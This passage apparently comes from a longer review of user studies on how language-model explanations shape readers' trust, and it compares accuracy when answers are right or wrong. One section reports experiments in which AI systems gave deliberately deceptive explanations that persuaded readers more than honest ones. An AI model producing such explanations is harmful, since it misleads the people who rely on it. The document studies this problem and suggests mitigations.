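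Better writing doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones if it makes the explanations for both more convincing. If she starts out 80% confident in an answer, and is convinced by 99% of explanations for right answers and 98% of explanations for wrong ones, her confidence should stay at about 80%, because nearly every explanation would convince her. Post-training may bring these two rates closer together, because raters reward explanations that sound good and often prefer ones that agree with them.

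### Longer explanations and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The 301 participants, all in the United States, read a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this measure, called the AUC, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. If ties count as half, the patient in the example would score 0.525.

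The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions, so these probabilities contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly erred by being too confident in the model.

The other 179 participants read explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Participants were more confident that an answer was right when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at spotting errors. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons. These scores were probably lower than 0.6 because the researchers had also varied how confident the explanations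 sounded, regardless of the model's actual confidence.

### Persuasion in both directions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. They asked 308 Americans difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. With each question, participants saw a response from "Theta", a fictional model that was right half the time. The researchers prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each response came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

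| What Theta's response contained | Participants' accuracy when Theta was right | Participants' accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made participants more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When there were no sources, participants rated the justification at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so how good it seemed didn't help them tell whether the answer was right. Explanations also made participants less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. For wrong answers, the share who said they would fell from 65% to 28%.

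Accuracy was very low when Theta was wrong, partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Theta's errors therefore often matched what participants would have guessed.

In an older experiment with a similar result, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*) had 80 crowdworkers judge claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. Those who read GPT-3.5's explanations were right 87% of the time when the explanation reached the correct verdict, compared with 61% for a group that saw only the claims. When the explanation reached the wrong verdict, they were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for the claims-only group.

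A third group read Wikipedia passages instead and scored 79% and 54% on the same two sets of claims. Overall accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), but readers took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. A developer who looked only at these averages would choose the explanations and miss how badly the wrong ones misled readers. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only 16 people.

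### Explanations designed to mislead

The wrong explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment were ordinary model errors. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested deliberate deception. Its 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict, which was false about half the time, and could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

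In one study, false verdicts changed beliefs more when they came with a reason, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. The researchers selected the explanations for quality, as someone running a disinformation campaign might, so the average explanation could be less persuasive.

Participants found an explanation less credible if its reasons did not support its verdict. In one explanation, the reasons given for believing a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax's plans to expand were that Newsmax supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Even if both were true, they would not show that it planned to expand. Doing well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind did not reliably protect participants from deception.

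One of the paper's examples is mislabelled, which is a reason for caution about the trivia results. The paper treats the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true and labels an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. If the researchers scored the item this way, they counted people who believed a correct explanation as deceived. One faulty item would change the results very little, but it raises doubts about how carefully they checked the others.

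In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) examined explanations designed to preserve trust in wrong answers. Each of 205 participants rated their trust in 40 answers on a 7-point scale. Thirty of the answers were wrong and came with such an explanation. Participants said the explanation was the main reason for about 65% of their ratings. Those ratings averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

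The effect varied by subject and difficulty. Participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones in biology, medicine and health (5.10 against 4.76), but much less in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98), perhaps because readers can check a calculation on the page. They also trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more on hard questions.

Average trust ratings fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session, even though three quarters of the answers were wrong. But people were only rating their trust, and they might be more careful if they had to act on the answers.

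### When explanations help

In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 20 volunteers to estimate how much one member of an online community trusted another, based on a network of known trust relationships. Each volunteer answered 12 questions twice, once with a model's explanation and once without. They report that accuracy was 28.97% higher and confidence 24.73% higher with the explanations.

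The task probably explains much of the difference from the other experiments. The volunteers had everything they needed to answer the question in front of them, so they could check each step of the explanation against the network. An explanation could also teach them a method, such as treating a chain of trust as only as strong as its weakest link. The lithium patient has no comparable information on her screen for checking what a chatbot says about her kidneys.

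Wang and colleagues also hid the model's final answer to encourage careful reading, so volunteers had to work out the conclusion themselves. The volunteers may have done better partly because they saw every question twice. The researchers do not report separate results for explanations that led to wrong answers, the kind that did harm in the other experiments.

The table compares the samples, the tasks and how often the AI system was right. The accuracy figure for Wang and colleagues comes from a larger set of questions about the same community.

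| Study | Participants | Task | Share of AI answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | 301 | Estimate whether a model's answer is right | 50–63% |
| Kim and colleagues | 308 | Answer difficult factual questions | 50% |
| Si and colleagues | 80, in groups of 16 | Check claims written to fool people | 78% |
| Danry and colleagues | 1,192 | Rate headlines or trivia statements | about 50% |
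| Fan and colleagues | 205 | Rate trust in answers | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | Estimate trust between members of a network | about 67% |

The last column matters because an explanation that makes people follow a model will help them if the model is usually right. In Si and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised people's accuracy by 26 percentage points when the explanations were right and lowered it by 14 when they were wrong. At those rates, people would do better with explanations than without help if the model was right more than 35% of the time. For explanations to help more than the Wikipedia passages, the model would have to be right about 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time.

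In Kim and colleagues' study, people were more accurate with sources alone than with sources and an explanation when Theta was right half the time. By a similar calculation, they would be more accurate with both if Theta were right more than about 57% of the time.

These thresholds assume that readers would react the same way to a more accurate model. If they did, current models' explanations would improve most readers' average results but still make each remaining error harder to notice. Wang and colleagues' result is an average over right and wrong explanations, so it is compatible with the others.

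### Experts and lay readers

None of these six experiments compares trained professionals with lay readers, but some suggest how knowledge might help. When Fan and colleagues' participants said they had relied mainly on their own knowledge, they rated right answers at 5.76 and wrong ones at 4.47. People who relied on the explanation rated wrong answers nearly the same, at 4.53. Knowledge seems to have made participants more confident in right answers without making them much more suspicious of wrong ones.

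The gap in trust between right and wrong answers also varied with education and age. Participants with a bachelor's or master's degree trusted wrong answers almost 0.6 points less than right ones, compared with 0.19 points for those with the least formal education. The gap was 0.14 points for people aged 18 to 24 and 1.07 for those over 65, although the oldest group was small. Fan and colleagues compared one trait at a time, so some of the apparent effect of age could be due to education, or the reverse.

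Participants who already trusted AI strongly distinguished between right and wrong answers better than most other groups did, rating right answers 5.78 on average and wrong answers 4.61. The paper nevertheless describes these participants as especially vulnerable, and they did give wrong answers high ratings.

Distrusting a model's answer doesn't help readers much if they lack the knowledge to judge it. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge and chose the model's answer to multiple-choice questions 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

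Readers who know a subject well may still not know how language models work. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked what they thought of its explanations. Nine thought that the responses at least partly described how ChatGPT had reached its answers. The three who firmly rejected this idea all knew a lot about language models. One said that ChatGPT was trained to give answers that "look like an explanation". A doctor might therefore spot the invented liver enzyme, yet still believe a chatbot's statement that it based its advice on a clinical guideline.

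Experts and lay readers judge an explanation's plausibility differently, so Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend accounting for readers' expertise when measuring it. Averaging the two groups' ratings could hide cases where patients find an explanation excellent but doctors find it dangerous.

### Helping readers notice errors

One way to help readers judge a model's answers is to have the model state how sure it is. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence and "I am sure" raised it. When the researchers looked only at responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

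However, the participants' own answers did not improve. They had only the model to consult, and a reader who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs another way to find the right one. The lithium patient, for example, could ask her pharmacist.

The reasons a model gives for being uncertain must also be sound. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity, but when prompted to sound unsure, it wrote that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible.

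Readers can also notice when an explanation contradicts itself. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of the consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

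Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions like these. They cite earlier research in which showing people conflicting answers from a model also made them rely on it less. Highlighting contradictions can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time, as happened with some wrong answers in Kalai and colleagues' two-answer check.

A third approach is to show the arguments for both sides. Another group in Si and colleagues' study read one GPT-3.5 explanation of why a claim was true and one of why it was false, without a verdict. They were misled less often than people who saw a single explanation, but their overall accuracy was no better than that of the group that read Wikipedia passages.

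Showing readers arguments for and against a claim works only if the case for the truth is visibly stronger. This was true for the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The argument against it relied on counting proposed missions as visits and on the mistaken idea that 14 moons contradicted "more than 13", so a reader could reject it without knowing any astronomy. A well-written argument for taking ibuprofen with lithium would be harder to reject, and showing it beside the argument against could make a settled risk look like an open question.

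Sources were the most effective addition in Kim and colleagues' experiment when Theta was wrong, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Another 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so reading them may account for only part of the difference.

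Nearly two thirds of the participants who opened a source still gave the wrong answer, even though the links, unlike many citations in chatbot answers, were real and mostly accurate. Participants also opened sources slightly less often when there was an explanation, though this could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest putting the sources above the explanation so that readers see them first.

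### Explanations as arguments

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that readers treat a self-explanation as an argument to evaluate and not as a report of the model's reasoning. For important decisions, they suggest that the model supply only arguments and a person draw the conclusion. In medicine, for example, the model could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor would decide. They also suggest using several models to argue for different views, since one may produce an objection that another misses.

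Their paper argues for a position without testing it, but some of the experiments offer indirect support. Wang and colleagues hid the model's answer and found that explanations helped. Si and colleagues showed participants arguments for both sides without a verdict, and participants relied less on wrong arguments. Danry and colleagues found that people give less credit to reasons that don't support the conclusion, so readers seem able to evaluate arguments to some extent. They are less able to tell whether the facts in an argument are true, and a deceptive explanation can be logically valid.

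An argument is enough for the lithium patient because they can check it against the drug label, but the rejected loan applicant needs to know what actually caused the decision.

Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Their proposal therefore works best when a person makes the decision and can check the facts. When a model makes the decision, they still want its explanations available for audits and appeals, but with additional checks for faithfulness.
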